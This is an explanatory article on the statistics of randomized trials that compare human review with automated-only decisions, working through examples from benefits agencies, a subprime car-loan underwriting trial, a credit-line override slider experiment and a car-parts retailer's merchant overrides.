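# Randomized trials that compare human-reviewed with automated-only processing

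## What randomizing human review can and cannot measure

Public agencies, lenders and hospitals use algorithms to decide benefit claims, approve loans and read medical scans. Often a person reviews the algorithm's output and can change it before it takes effect. The usual argument for employing that person is that people catch the machine's mistakes. Randomized trials can test this argument. Researchers randomly assign cases, staff, sites or periods to get human review, or to get less of it or none, and compare the results. Researchers have run such trials, and some similar studies, in lending, retail, breast screening, pretrial release, child protection, heart imaging, veterans' benefits, and tax and benefit audits.

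Nav, Norway's benefits agency, decides some applications for child benefit, unemployment benefit and retirement pensions through an automated-only pathway, in which the algorithm's output takes effect without a person examining the case. If a similar agency had a clerk compare each output with the claim's documents and replace it where she disagreed, that would be a human-reviewed pathway, and each replacement would be an override. The question for a trial is what the clerk's review adds.

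### Two possible endings for every claim

Every claim has two possible outcomes, one for each pathway, which statisticians call potential outcomes. In the notation of the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), claim *i* has outcome Y<sub>i</sub>(1) with review and Y<sub>i</sub>(0) without it, and the effect of review on that claim is Y<sub>i</sub>(1) − Y<sub>i</sub>(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, because each claim goes through only one pathway. A trial can still estimate the average effect over many claims. This average is the pathway effect, the difference in average outcomes between cases assigned to one pathway and cases assigned to another.

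Agencies tend to send clerks the hard claims. If an agency skipped the trial and compared the claims its clerks reviewed with the rest, the clerks could look worse than an algorithm they would beat on every type of claim. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives a medical example of the same problem. One treatment for kidney stones succeeded more often than its rival in patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and in patients with large stones (73% against 69%). Its overall success rate was lower (78% against 83%) because doctors gave it to 77% of the patients with large stones, which were harder to treat, and only 24% of those with small stones.

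Random assignment removes this problem because it doesn't depend on how hard a claim is. The textbook gives an example with 500 simulated patients and a treatment that harms them by about 0.5 units on average. If a doctor with perfect foresight treats only the patients it will help, the treated patients come out 2.17 units ahead of the untreated. If the doctor decides by coin flip instead, the difference is −0.55, which is close to the true average effect.

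Under *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance for reporting trials, assignment is random only if each participant has a known probability of receiving each intervention and an unpredictable chance process decides which one they receive. Sending odd-numbered claims to clerks would not qualify. With several hundred cases or more, simple randomization usually gives arms that are roughly alike in known and unknown respects. Balance in the unknown respects is the main benefit, because nobody has to list in advance everything that makes a claim hard.

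The unit of randomization is whatever is assigned at random, which can be a claim, a clerk, an office or a month. The choice of unit greatly affects what the result means.

Claims are also not always processed as assigned. A backlog may keep clerks from opening some claims in the reviewed arm, and an angry phone call may lead a clerk to open a claim in the automated-only arm. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps these claims in the arms they were randomly assigned to. *Why intention-to-treat matters* (Ferreira and Tanni, 2026) explains the reason with a Brazilian trial of breathing support in which 117 of 1,766 patients switched treatment, some because they were getting worse. Regrouping patients by the treatment they received would mix the effect of the treatment with the effect of how sick they were. Regrouping claims would cause a similar problem, because clerks short of time do not skip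 claims at random. The pathway effect is therefore the effect of a policy of sending claims to review, including whatever backlogs and lapses the agency has.

### One net result, many possible reviewers

For example, a trial might have 10,000 claims in each arm and an algorithm that gets 200 of them wrong in each. If the automated-only arm ends with 200 wrong decisions and the reviewed arm with 160, the pathway effect is 40 fewer errors per 10,000 claims, or 0.4 percentage points.

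Reviewer error capture is the share of the algorithm's errors that reviewers notice and correct, and the totals are consistent with any value from 20% to 100%. The clerks may have caught 40 of the 200 errors and introduced none, or they may have caught all 200 and introduced 160 new ones by overriding correct outputs.

| Errors caught | Errors introduced | Errors left | Reviewer error capture | Share of correct outputs spoiled |
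|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 160 | 20% | 0% |
| 80 | 40 | 160 | 40% | 0.4% |
| 120 | 80 | 160 | 60% | 0.8% |
| 160 | 120 | 160 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 100% | 1.6% |

Let *c* be capture and *f* the share of correct outputs that the clerks spoil. The net gain is then 200*c* − 9,800*f*. The trial measures only this total, which is 40, so it can't determine *c* and *f* separately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for cues that something is wrong. In those terms, *c* is the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1 in the example, so a false-alarm rate that looks negligible can cancel most of the gain from correcting wrong ones.

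The agency should get the clerks to look harder for errors if they caught 40 and introduced none, but it should have someone check their overrides if they caught 200 and introduced 160.

A bigger trial would not show how many errors the clerks introduced. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) proved that, outside degenerate cases, researchers cannot determine what fraction of people a change makes worse off, even with unlimited experimental data, and derived the tightest bounds that the data allow. For a change that improves the average, the lower bound is zero if researchers know nothing else about the cases. The upper bound is the smaller of two numbers: the share of cases that end well under the old process and the share that end badly under the new one. Here those are 98% and 1.6%, so the clerks introduced between 0 and 160 errors. The same limit applies to the probability that a treatment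 benefits someone. According to *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023), people commonly misunderstand this, and determining the probability exactly would require strong assumptions that nobody can test.

Kallus also showed that sorting cases by type can tighten the bounds. Suppose that review raises errors on simple claims from 50 to 80 and lowers them on complicated claims from 150 to 80. The clerks must have introduced at least 30 errors among the simple claims and caught at least 70 among the complicated ones. Capture is therefore at least 70 of the 200 original errors, or 35%. The upper bound stays at 100%.

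This analysis treats the counts as exact, but in a real trial of this size, the 95% confidence interval around those 40 errors would run from about 3 to 77.

### What would narrow the range

Researchers could answer this question with a log of the algorithm's original output for every claim in both arms, made before anyone could change it, and a record of the true answer for every claim, including those the clerks didn't change.

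The log is easy to produce. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) points out that an algorithm can run on cases where nobody sees its output, as long as the system records what it would have recommended. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can combine the log with the pathway effect to work out how many errors reviewers caught and how many they introduced. Every override either corrects an error or introduces one, so the number of overrides is the sum of the two counts, and the pathway effect is their difference. If the clerks in the example overrode 200 outputs, they caught 120 errors and introduced 80. This method fails for payment amounts, because a clerk can replace one wrong amount with another. Logging both arms also lets researchers check whether the algorithm erred about equally often in each, as assumed in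 the example.

Finding the correct decision takes more work, because someone has to rework the claim from the documents, preferably without seeing what the clerk decided. Agencies cannot be relied on to have done this already. Sweden's national audit office recommended that the country's social insurance, tax and transport agencies follow up their automated decisions to ensure that they are correct (Riksrevisionen, 2020). Appeals are a poor substitute, since few people contest an overpayment. Checking only the decisions that clerks overrode shows the errors they caught and introduced but not the errors they missed, so the share of errors caught cannot be calculated. In some fields, the decision makes it impossible to learn the correct answer. For example, nobody learns whether a refused borrower would have repaid, a problem that researchers call selective labels.

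Researchers who have both records can count capture within the reviewed arm, without using the automated-only arm. They can do the same in a paired design, in which every case goes through both pathways.

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person and a team of AI agents ran three experiments together, and the researchers used a log to trace who introduced each error and who caught it. The person detected 12% of the errors made by one group of agents in two of the experiments, and 26% in the third. The person also introduced errors, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten, which the agents corrected. There were only three experiments and nothing was randomized, but the log let the researchers separate the errors the person caught from those the person introduced, which a trial's net figure combines.

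Capture has two steps, noticing an error and correcting it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation about the US food benefit SNAP, models them separately. An AI system flags suspected errors in cases, and a reviewer tries to fix them. At baseline, the simulation assumes that the system flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged, so about 64% of detectable errors are corrected. It also assumes that one flag in five is false and that failed corrections take up review time, as successful ones do. A trial could record what actually happens at each of these points.

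### When one claim's assignment affects another

Reasoning about potential outcomes assumes no interference, meaning that what happens to one claim doesn't depend on which pathway other claims take. *A First Course in Causal Inference* pairs this with a second assumption, that each treatment comes in a single version. Human review can violate both, because a reviewer might spend twenty minutes on a file or click through it in twenty seconds, depending on how many other claims are waiting for review.

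In *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024) used a queue to model trials in which a limited staff serves the treated group, so that each new subject can lengthen the wait for the others. With staff numbers fixed, the measured effect begins to shrink once enrolment passes a threshold. Past some point, recruiting more subjects makes the trial less likely to detect an effect, contrary to the usual advice. Their running example is Keheala, a service that helps tuberculosis patients in Kenya keep to their treatment. Its support staff were not always available as soon as a patient qualified for outreach. Boutilier and colleagues therefore want trialists to report service levels beside their results. The benefits agency would report the number of clerks and the waiting time, because reviewing ten thousand claims with twenty clerks is a different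 treatment from reviewing them with five.

Clerks also carry habits from one claim to the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, modelled judges who see an algorithm's recommendation in only some of their cases. In one version, a judge follows the recommendations only after they have appeared in more than a certain share of her cases. If that share is 60% and a trial shows the recommendation in half the cases, she almost always ignores it and the trial finds next to no effect, although she would follow it every time if the court adopted it for all cases. In other versions, she becomes less willing to follow the recommendations as she sees more high-risk predictions, or more mistakes.

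How far real reviewers behave like this is an open question, but Wang and Baiocchi showed that when people adapt to an algorithm, randomizing case by case generally gives a biased estimate of the difference between using it everywhere and using it nowhere. Of the 274 trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated exposure in any way.

Contamination is the influence of one arm on the other. Suppose the clerks notice that the algorithm misreads part-time wages, and the agency fixes the fault. Decisions in the automated-only arm then improve too, so the measured gap narrows even though the clerks did useful work. Magill, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, reviewed 234 reports of mental-health trials and found that the two main causes were staff who deliver both treatments and talk between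 people in different arms. Only 23 trials counted how many control participants had received the other arm's treatment. The median share was 13%, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 5% to 33%. Although a benefits office differs from a mental-health clinic, the first cause is also present there when the same clerk works in both arms.

Assigning whole offices keeps the arms separate but requires a larger sample, because claims from the same office resemble each other and so each adds less information. The required sample grows by the factor 1 + *I*(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of claims per office and *I*, the intraclass correlation, measures the resemblance. With 100 claims per office and a correlation of only 0.02, the trial needs almost three times as many claims as one that assigns claims individually. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster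 randomized trial* also warns of a higher risk of bias and advises randomizing individuals wherever possible. The stepped-wedge trial, in which offices switch to the new process one after another, is a type of cluster randomized trial.

### Delay, behaviour and clerks' time

Besides correcting and introducing errors, human review delays decisions. A family that waits three extra weeks for child benefit may fall behind on the rent even if the decision comes out the same. The pathway effect includes that harm if the trial measures an outcome the delay affects, such as rent arrears three months after the claim, but not if the only outcome is whether the decision was right. Some claimants will give up while they wait, and the analysis has to include them. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance for trial protocols, recommends analysing outcome data from all participants in the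 group to which they were randomly allocated.

Applicants may react to whether a person reviewed their case. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, states in its automated decisions that they were made automatically and includes instructions for an appeal. If people contest automated decisions more readily than a clerk's, the extra appeals are part of the pathway effect, because they result from the assignment. The pathway effect does not include how carefully applicants fill in the form if the pathway is randomly assigned after the form arrives, because applicants in both arms faced the same odds of review when they filled it in.

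Randomizing review can also miss its effect on staff upstream, and that effect can be large. Professional tennis provides a measurement from a setting where a machine reviews human decisions. Officials call a ball in or out, and the Hawk-Eye camera system checks the calls that players challenge. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared officials' initial calls with and without this review. Under review, officials mistakenly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often on balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and mistakenly called "out" 4.1 points less often on balls up to 20 mm inside it. A plausible reason is that when an "out" call is reversed, the umpire has to make a contentious ruling on whether to replay the point.

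Nobody randomized the introduction of Hawk-Eye, so other differences between tournaments could account for part of the shift. Benefit trials usually lack the initial decision and a highly accurate record of the right answer, but the tennis data include both, even for calls that no player challenged. The shift also affects how much review is worth. On one simple set of assumptions, Almog and colleagues calculated that counting the changed calls justified about 32% more spending on review than assuming that officials' calls stayed the same. A trial that opened a random half of the balls to challenge, and told officials which half only after the call, would have missed the change because officials would have made every call under the same prospect of review. To capture the effect of anticipating review, a trial has to randomize whole tournaments or whole benefit offices and tell staff beforehand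 whether their decisions will be open to review.

Human review also takes clerks' time away from other work. Kela says one advantage of automation is that it can move the freed resources to customer advice and support. When clerks go back to checking claims, people waiting for advice lose out. Those people are outside the trial or spread over both arms, so a claim-level pathway effect doesn't include their loss. A trial that randomly assigns offices and measures all of each office's work would include it.

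A pathway effect is still a valid measure of policy when these routes are present, but they make it harder to infer the quality of decisions from what later happened to people. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied a judge with and without an algorithm's risk assessment. They had to assume that showing the assessment changed outcomes only through the judge's decision. A judge who told the arrestee about the assessment could break that assumption.

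### Four contrasts

Trials of "human review" make different comparisons, though people often cite them as if they all made the same one. Two more invented figures show how much these can differ. Suppose a clerk who decides claims alone, with no algorithm, makes 300 errors per 10,000, and a second clerk who checks after the first lowers the total from 160 to 150. Suppose also that a clerk who sees the algorithm's output while deciding does as well as one who reviews that output.

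| Contrast | Errors per 10,000 claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Review against no review | 160 against 200 | 40 fewer |
| Two reviewers against one | 150 against 160 | 10 fewer |
| A human in place of a machine | 300 against 200 | 100 more |
| A human with an algorithm against a human without one | 160 against 300 | 140 fewer |

Only a trial of review against no review compares unchecked output with the same output checked by a person. A trial of two reviewers against one measures what the second adds after the first has finished. The ten errors in the table are little guide to the first clerk's effect, because her checking removed 40. The question of what a second reviewer adds often comes up in breast screening, because European practice is double reading, in which two readers examine each mammogram.

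When a human replaces the machine, she has no output to correct, so error capture does not apply. The result is also a poor guide to how much she would help as a reviewer. The clerk in the table makes 100 more errors than the algorithm when she decides claims alone, but her review of its decisions still reduces the number of errors, presumably because the two make mistakes on different claims.

The comparison between a human with an algorithm and a human without one is the easiest to misread. A person decides in both arms, so the reduction of 140 errors is the algorithm's contribution, not the benefit of keeping a person involved. Removing the person would add 40 errors, but a trial with only those two arms could not measure this, because the algorithm does not decide alone in either arm. Ben-Michael and colleagues had this problem in their study of the judge. They could compute the algorithm's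 recommendation for every case, which let them put bounds on how it would have done alone, but not estimate it outright.

Some trials of review make none of these comparisons. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors through Predictive Modeling* (2026), a registered US trial, randomizes whether a predictive model or the current rules select food-benefit cases for review. Reviewers work in both arms, so the results will help show how to choose cases but will not measure the value of reviewing them.

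## Car loan applications assigned to a human or a machine underwriter

At the end of 2012, a US company that buys subprime car loans (loans to people with poor credit records) installed software that could decide on its own whether to accept an application and on what terms. The company kept its human underwriters and randomly assigned each application, with even odds, to one of them or to the machine. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that the machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often than the humans' loans. Nobody checked the machine's decisions, so the trial compares human underwriters with a machine and doesn't test human review of a machine's decisions.

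The machine underwriter was simple. According to the published appendix by Jansen and colleagues, it was an equation, estimated by regression, that converted facts such as credit score and income into a measure of default risk. The human underwriters used the lender's guidelines, which sorted loans into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate.

### How a lender wins a loan

A customer first agrees on a car and a price with the dealer. The dealership then sends the credit application to several lenders through an online platform, and each lender refuses it or offers terms. According to *Product Sales Incentive Spillovers to the Lending Market* (Jansen, Pierce and colleagues, 2022), the dealership takes the bid that earns it the most among those the customer will accept. *Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft of the underwriting study, reports three to ten rival bidders. Most applications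 therefore did not become loans from this lender. In a 2021 talk, Jansen and colleagues said that about 2 million applications had been randomly assigned and about 140,000 (7%) had become loans.

A low interest rate helps a lender win the auction but earns it less afterwards. Human underwriters, unlike the machine, earned a commission when they won. Indarte (2021), in a conference discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, reported that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. If the $41 mattered more to them than the quarterly pay, they would tend to offer rates that were too low.

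### The size of the difference

Jansen and colleagues defined profit as the present value of everything a loan paid back, including money recovered after a default, minus what the lender paid for the loan. They divided this by what the lender paid. The headline percentages are relative differences, which are larger than the differences in percentage points.

| | Human | Machine minus human | Relative difference |
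|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per dollar invested | 26.4% | +2.7 points | +10.2% |
| Default rate | about 23.5% | −1.6 points | −6.8% |
| Interest rate | 18.7% | +0.44 points | +2.4% |

So the machine's loans had between one and two fewer defaults per hundred, at a lender where nearly a quarter of borrowers default.

About 41% of the loans were still running when the data ended in July 2019, so part of their profit is forecast from a model of the lender's older loans. The forecasts don't seem to explain the machine's lead, which was 2.5 points among the 18,887 loans whose full term had ended by then.

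The difference in defaults took more than 18 months to appear. In the early draft, which followed 91,498 loans for at least three years, the two arms had nearly the same default rate at 12 and 18 months. The gap was 0.8 percentage points at 24 months and 1.7 at 36.

### Riskier loans and the 125% line

The machine's lead in profit was largest for the weakest borrowers. The published appendix splits the loans into thirds by credit score and by the ratio of debt payments to income, and gives this lead in percentage points for each combination.

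| | High debt | Medium debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium credit score | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| High credit score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The abstract of *Rise of the Machines* describes human and machine performance as similar for low-risk, less complex loans. This somewhat overstates the similarity, since the machine leads by at least 1.8 points throughout this table.

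Jansen and colleagues also measured complexity, meaning how far off a prediction of default is likely to be for a given kind of loan. They estimated it from more than 15 years of loans made before the experiment. A loan can be risky without being complex, since a borrower who is almost certain to default is easy to predict. In a regression that included both complexity and the risk of default, the machine's lead grew with complexity but not detectably with risk. Jansen and colleagues take this as a sign that people have a limited capacity to weigh many facts at once.

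They found a second pattern that points to the commission instead. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above a loan-to-value ratio of 125% (a $12,500 loan on a $10,000 car). Above that ratio, an underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more, which made the bid less likely to win. Loans underwritten by humans clustered just below 125%, and the borrowers on those loans had lower credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies than the pattern at nearby ratios would predict.

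The humans also charged these borrowers relatively low interest. The machine's rates were 0.17 points higher than the humans' for loans just over the line and 0.44 points higher for loans at or just under it. The machine's profit was 2.3 points higher at neighbouring ratios and 7.5 points higher just below the line. The gap in defaults within three years was about 1 point at neighbouring ratios, too small to distinguish from zero, and about 9 points just below the line.

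Indarte pointed out that the two explanations may be hard to separate. If complex loans are easier to manipulate, the complexity result could be further evidence of bad incentives rather than limited ability. She proposed checking whether the bunching was worse among complex loans, and whether the humans beat the machine at maximizing their own pay. The answer affects how far the trial's results apply to people in general, because underwriters on a flat salary might have done better than these did.

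### Only funded loans have outcomes

Random assignment made the two sets of applications similar, but the resulting loans could still differ. An application became a loan only if its underwriter approved it and won the auction for it, and the human and machine underwriters differed at both steps.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Each arm receives 1,000 applications. Half come from safe borrowers, of whom 10% default, and half from risky borrowers, of whom 40% default. Each arm ends up with 100 loans.

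| | Human arm | Machine arm |
|---|---|---|
| Applications (safe, risky) | 500, 500 | 500, 500 |
| Loans (safe, risky) | 50, 50 | 60, 40 |
| Defaults (safe, risky) | 5, 20 | 6, 16 |
| Default rate | 25% | 22% |

Loans underwritten by the machine have a default rate 12% lower, in relative terms, than loans underwritten by humans. The difference comes from which borrowers received loans, because a borrower's chance of default does not depend on who handled the application. Choosing safer borrowers is part of an underwriter's job and benefits the lender, but the risky borrowers the machine passed over may well have taken a loan from a rival bidder and defaulted there.

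Statisticians call this post-treatment selection bias. It can arise when researchers compare only the cases that pass a later step and the treatment affects which cases pass. It's easy to overlook. The abstract of a 2020 working paper by Jansen and colleagues describes the sample as 140,000 randomly assigned applications. In fact, about 2 million applications were randomly assigned, and the 140,000 are the loans that resulted.

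In the early draft, 52.9% of borrowers funded by human underwriters had a past bankruptcy, compared with 34.3% of those funded by the machine. The human-funded borrowers also had higher average incomes ($4,620 a month against $4,247) and slightly higher credit scores (531 against 526). With about 70,000 loans on each side, chance cannot explain a gap of almost 19 points in bankruptcies. Either the humans and the machine funded different kinds of applicants, or the applications were not assigned randomly. Indarte asked for data on the rejected applicants, which would help show which explanation is right.

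Jansen and colleagues had two main answers. The first is that the humans made 69,945 loans and the machine made 70,990, so the machine seems to have accepted applicants or won auctions about as often. This helps address the concern that the machine earned more per loan by making fewer loans. An intention-to-treat analysis would include every application and enter a profit of zero for each one that never became a loan. Average loan size was almost identical in the two arms, so by that measure the machine would stay ahead unless it funded about 9% fewer loans per application. Similar loan counts don't show that the borrowers were alike, however, since both arms of the invented example also have 100 loans.

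Even this depends on how many applications each arm received. According to the early draft, managers grew more confident in the machine and gave it more of the loans near the end of the period. If the machine received about 53% of all applications over the whole period, it funded 9% fewer loans per application, since the loan counts were similar, and it would no longer have a higher profit per application. A count of applications by arm and month would show whether this happened.

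Jansen and colleagues also used statistical adjustment to compare loans with similar credit scores, debts, bankruptcies, cars and dealers. After adjustment, the machine's advantage in profit shrank only from 2.7 to 2.4 points, and its advantage in defaults grew from 1.6 to 2.1 points. The default advantage grew partly because borrowers with a past bankruptcy defaulted less often than otherwise similar borrowers, and the human group had more of them. These borrowers may have defaulted less often because they had to look good in some other way to get a loan.

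The adjustment makes it unlikely that the recorded traits explain the machine's lead. It cannot account for traits missing from the data, and some of the variables it holds fixed, such as the size of the loan relative to the car's value, may partly reflect the underwriter's decisions.

The evidence that the lender did better with the machine is therefore fairly good, provided the application counts were close to even. There is weaker evidence that the machine would have made a better loan to the same borrower, because that claim concerns only applicants whom both the humans and the machine would have funded. Only 7% of applications became loans, so those applicants could be most of the sample or a small part of it. The comparisons by risk, by complexity and around the 125% line have the same weakness because they compare only funded loans.

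### What a reviewer would have done

The human underwriters worked in place of the machine and never saw its decisions, so the 10.2% figure does not measure how much they would have helped or hurt the results by reviewing those decisions.

The early draft mentions that dealers sometimes gave the human underwriter information about a customer that the equation lacked, which helped the customer get credit. Such information might lead an underwriter to approve good loans that the machine would refuse, but dealers want the sale and might also talk her into approving bad ones. The humans' interest rates were slightly further than the machine's from what the recorded facts predicted, by about 0.06 standard deviations, which could reflect extra knowledge or inconsistency.

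A reviewer's pay would also matter, because someone paid $41 per contract would have a reason to cut the machine's prices, especially near the 125% line. Indarte ended her discussion by asking how much managerial override is desirable. The lender would have needed a third arm to answer that, in which the machine priced each loan and a person could change the price. Another experiment comes closer to this design by randomly giving people permission to adjust a credit model.

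### Whose profit

The trial had no record of the right decision for each application, so lender profit was the measure of a good decision. Profit counts both defaults and interest, and an underwriter cannot raise it by refusing everyone who looks slightly risky, at least if the analysis includes applications that did not become loans. It leaves out wages, so it somewhat understates the lender's gain from automation, although those wages, at $41, are only about 0.2% of a typical $17,800 loan.

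But when decisions are judged by profit, charging a higher price also counts as a better decision. On a typical 69-month loan in the study, an extra 0.44 percentage points of interest costs the borrower about $4.50 a month, or roughly $300 in total. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform. They found lower profits on loans to men and to Black borrowers, and took this as a sign that those groups had received relatively favourable prices. By the same reasoning, part of the machine's lead in profit may be money transferred from borrowers to the lender.

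A trial that measures only profit can also miss harm to borrowers entirely. Jansen, Pierce and colleagues studied subprime loans for cars sold at the end of the month, when dealers push new cars to reach manufacturers' sales targets. These loans were 10% more likely to default within two years than loans from earlier in the month, yet they earned lenders just as much.

The machine's loans defaulted less often, and fewer defaults would be good for borrowers. But because of the selection problem, the trial can't show that applicants sent to the machine were less likely to lose a car. They may have borrowed elsewhere, and the lender's data don't include those loans.

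The managers presumably judged the machine by the same kind of loan performance, so their decision to give it more loans is not independent support for the result. The decision also complicates the analysis, because newer loans have had less time to default and an arm with more of them looks safer than it is. In the early draft's raw averages, 24.5% of the humans' loans and 21.3% of the machine's had defaulted, a gap of 3.2 points, twice the reported 1.6. Jansen and colleagues accounted for loan age by comparing loans made in the same month. This comparison is valid if chance still decided which applications went to the machine, even at uneven odds, but not if managers had begun to choose them.

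## Randomly allowing people to override a model

In the car loan trial, the human underwriters could not change the machine's decisions. Two other experiments randomized whether people could override a model. In one, some business lenders got a slider for changing a credit model's recommendation, and their customers paid more promptly. In the other, a car-parts retailer followed its merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others. The overrides lowered profits on average but raised profits on new products.

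### Lenders with a slider

Businesses that supply other businesses often let them pay later, which makes the supplier a lender. Credit2B, a credit information platform, gives these lenders a score and a recommended credit line for each customer, both based on a neural network's predictions of who will pay on time. At the end of November 2018, *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) randomly gave about half of 428 lenders a slider that moved the recommended line up or down. The experiment randomized by parent company, so either all of a company's branches had the slider or none did. An email told the slider group to use it where they had private information about a customer. Neither group knew about the experiment.

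The control lenders could also depart from the model, though some needed a manager's approval. Before the experiment, actual loans differed from the recommended line by about 51% on average in both groups. The slider made departures easier because it changed the credit report, which many lenders needed to get a loan approved. The trial therefore compares more discretion with less, and neither arm is automated-only.

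The platform didn't record how often lenders moved the slider, so Costello and colleagues inferred its use from the loans. The average gap between loan and recommendation grew by 18 percentage points more in the slider group, but total lending did not detectably change. Lenders made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and shifted credit from their safest customers to those with lower scores.

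The main outcome was the share of each loan that went from current to up to 30 days late, averaged over a lender's portfolio. An intention-to-treat analysis covered January and February 2019. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Borrowers | Late share, slider minus control (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.0 | −20.8 to −5.2 |
| Private firms without social media accounts | −17.8 | −27.8 to −7.8 |
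| Private firms with social media accounts | −4.5 | −14.3 to 5.3 |
| Publicly traded firms | −1.3 | −8.7 to 6.1 |
| Firms with few lenders | −5.1 | −27.6 to 17.4 |
| Firms with many lenders | +24.9 | −4.3 to 54.1 |

The slider group also had fewer loans sent to collection agencies, and its borrowers' scores from the credit bureau Experian rose 2.8 points more on a 100-point scale.

Costello and colleagues conclude that discretion helps with firms about which little public information exists, and that the model does as well as people for firms on social media. But lenders also used their discretion less on firms with social media accounts. Their departures from the model grew by 19 points for private firms without accounts and by 7 points for those with them. The smaller benefit for firms on social media may simply reflect lenders making fewer or smaller changes.

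For firms with many lenders, the slider seems to have made late payment worse. Costello and colleagues suggest that lenders knowingly took more risk to win sales, and report 68% more orders in the slider group. That figure is a difference in logarithms, so it corresponds to nearly twice as many orders, with a 95% interval from 4% more to almost four times as many. Such a large increase is hard to believe because total credit didn't grow. The split by number of lenders is also doubtful, since the overall improvement of 13 points doesn't fall between the estimates for the two groups.

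Two months is a short follow-up. In the car loan trial, the difference in defaults took more than 18 months to appear. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance.

### Merchants who kept parts on the shelf

The second experiment took place at a US retailer of replacement car parts. An algorithm forecast demand for each part in each store, using local car registrations, weather and sales history, and flagged poor sellers for removal. The company's merchants, who decide what its stores stock, could override the algorithm. They kept more than half of the flagged parts, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

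For 12 months, the retailer followed the merchants' decisions in some stores and the algorithm's in a random selection of others. It drew the stores separately for each part, and the algorithm's decision applied in about 15% of them. The unit of randomization was therefore a part in a store, so the same store could follow the algorithm for a brake pad and the merchants for a fuel pump.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that the overrides reduced profitability, including the cost of holding stock, by 5.77%. The overrides lowered profitability for parts with mature or declining sales, which were the vast majority of parts, but raised it by more than 23% for parts still in their growth stage.

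New parts have little sales history for an algorithm to use. Merchants can ask suppliers, who see early demand because they also sell to the dealerships that do repairs under warranty. Interviews confirmed that merchants do this. This is a plausible explanation, but nobody randomized who talked to suppliers.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain found the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, and profitability rose by 4.92% compared with automation alone. Perhaps merchants know more about demand than about how much stock is worth holding, and changing the forecast uses only their knowledge of demand. The two trials may also have differed in other ways.

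### From permission to the effect of an override

Both main experiments randomized either who got the slider or where an override took effect. But lenders and merchants chose which cases to change, so simply comparing overridden cases with the rest would be misleading.

The intention-to-treat effect avoids this problem, but it averages over every case in the arm with permission, including those nobody changed. Suppose that people override a share *p* of the cases in that arm and that nobody can override in the other. Let *e* be the average effect of permission on the cases they override, and *d* its average effect on the rest. Then

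intention-to-treat effect = *p* × *e* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

If permission to override affects outcomes only through the overrides themselves, a case that nobody would override ends the same way in both arms. Then *d* is zero, and *e* is the intention-to-treat effect divided by *p*. Economists call this quotient an instrumental-variables estimate and the assumption the exclusion restriction.

For example, suppose a trial has 10,000 cases in each arm and scores each outcome out of 100. Allowing overrides raises the average score by 0.6 points, and people override 12% of cases. If the total gain of 6,000 points comes entirely from the 1,200 overridden cases, those cases gain an average of 5 points each. The margin of error grows in the same proportion, so 0.6 give or take 0.5 becomes 5 give or take about 4.

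If people in the control arm also override some cases, say 4%, the divisor is the difference between the shares of cases overridden in the two arms. The estimate becomes 0.6 ÷ 0.08, or 7.5 points, and applies only to cases that people override because they have permission. The estimate also assumes that permission never discourages an override.

This calculation isn't possible for the slider trial, because the share of recommendations that lenders changed is unknown in both arms. Dividing by the 18-point growth in departures from the model would give a number with no clear meaning, because that measure treats cuts and increases alike.

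The merchants' loss per override in the 2020 experiment can only be estimated roughly, because it depends on which parts the 5.77% loss was averaged over. If the average covers all flagged parts, and merchants overrode at least half of them, the loss per override is at most about 11.5% of a flagged part's average profit. If it covers only the overridden parts, the loss per override is 5.77%.

Established products made up 97% of the products in the 2025 experiment, and merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of them. Dividing the overall profit gain of 4.92% by 0.8 gives a gain per override of about 6% of an average product's profit. However, the tenth of products with the highest gross margin brought in about two-thirds of the net gain, according to Kesavan and colleagues' appendix. Overrides appear to have reduced profits in three of the four tenths with the lowest gross margins.

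### When permission changes more than the overrides

People who can override a model may examine every case more closely. A lender who opens a customer's file to decide whether to move the slider might notice an unpaid invoice, phone the customer and collect the money without changing the credit line. Permission to override then improves a case that nobody overrode, so *d* is no longer zero.

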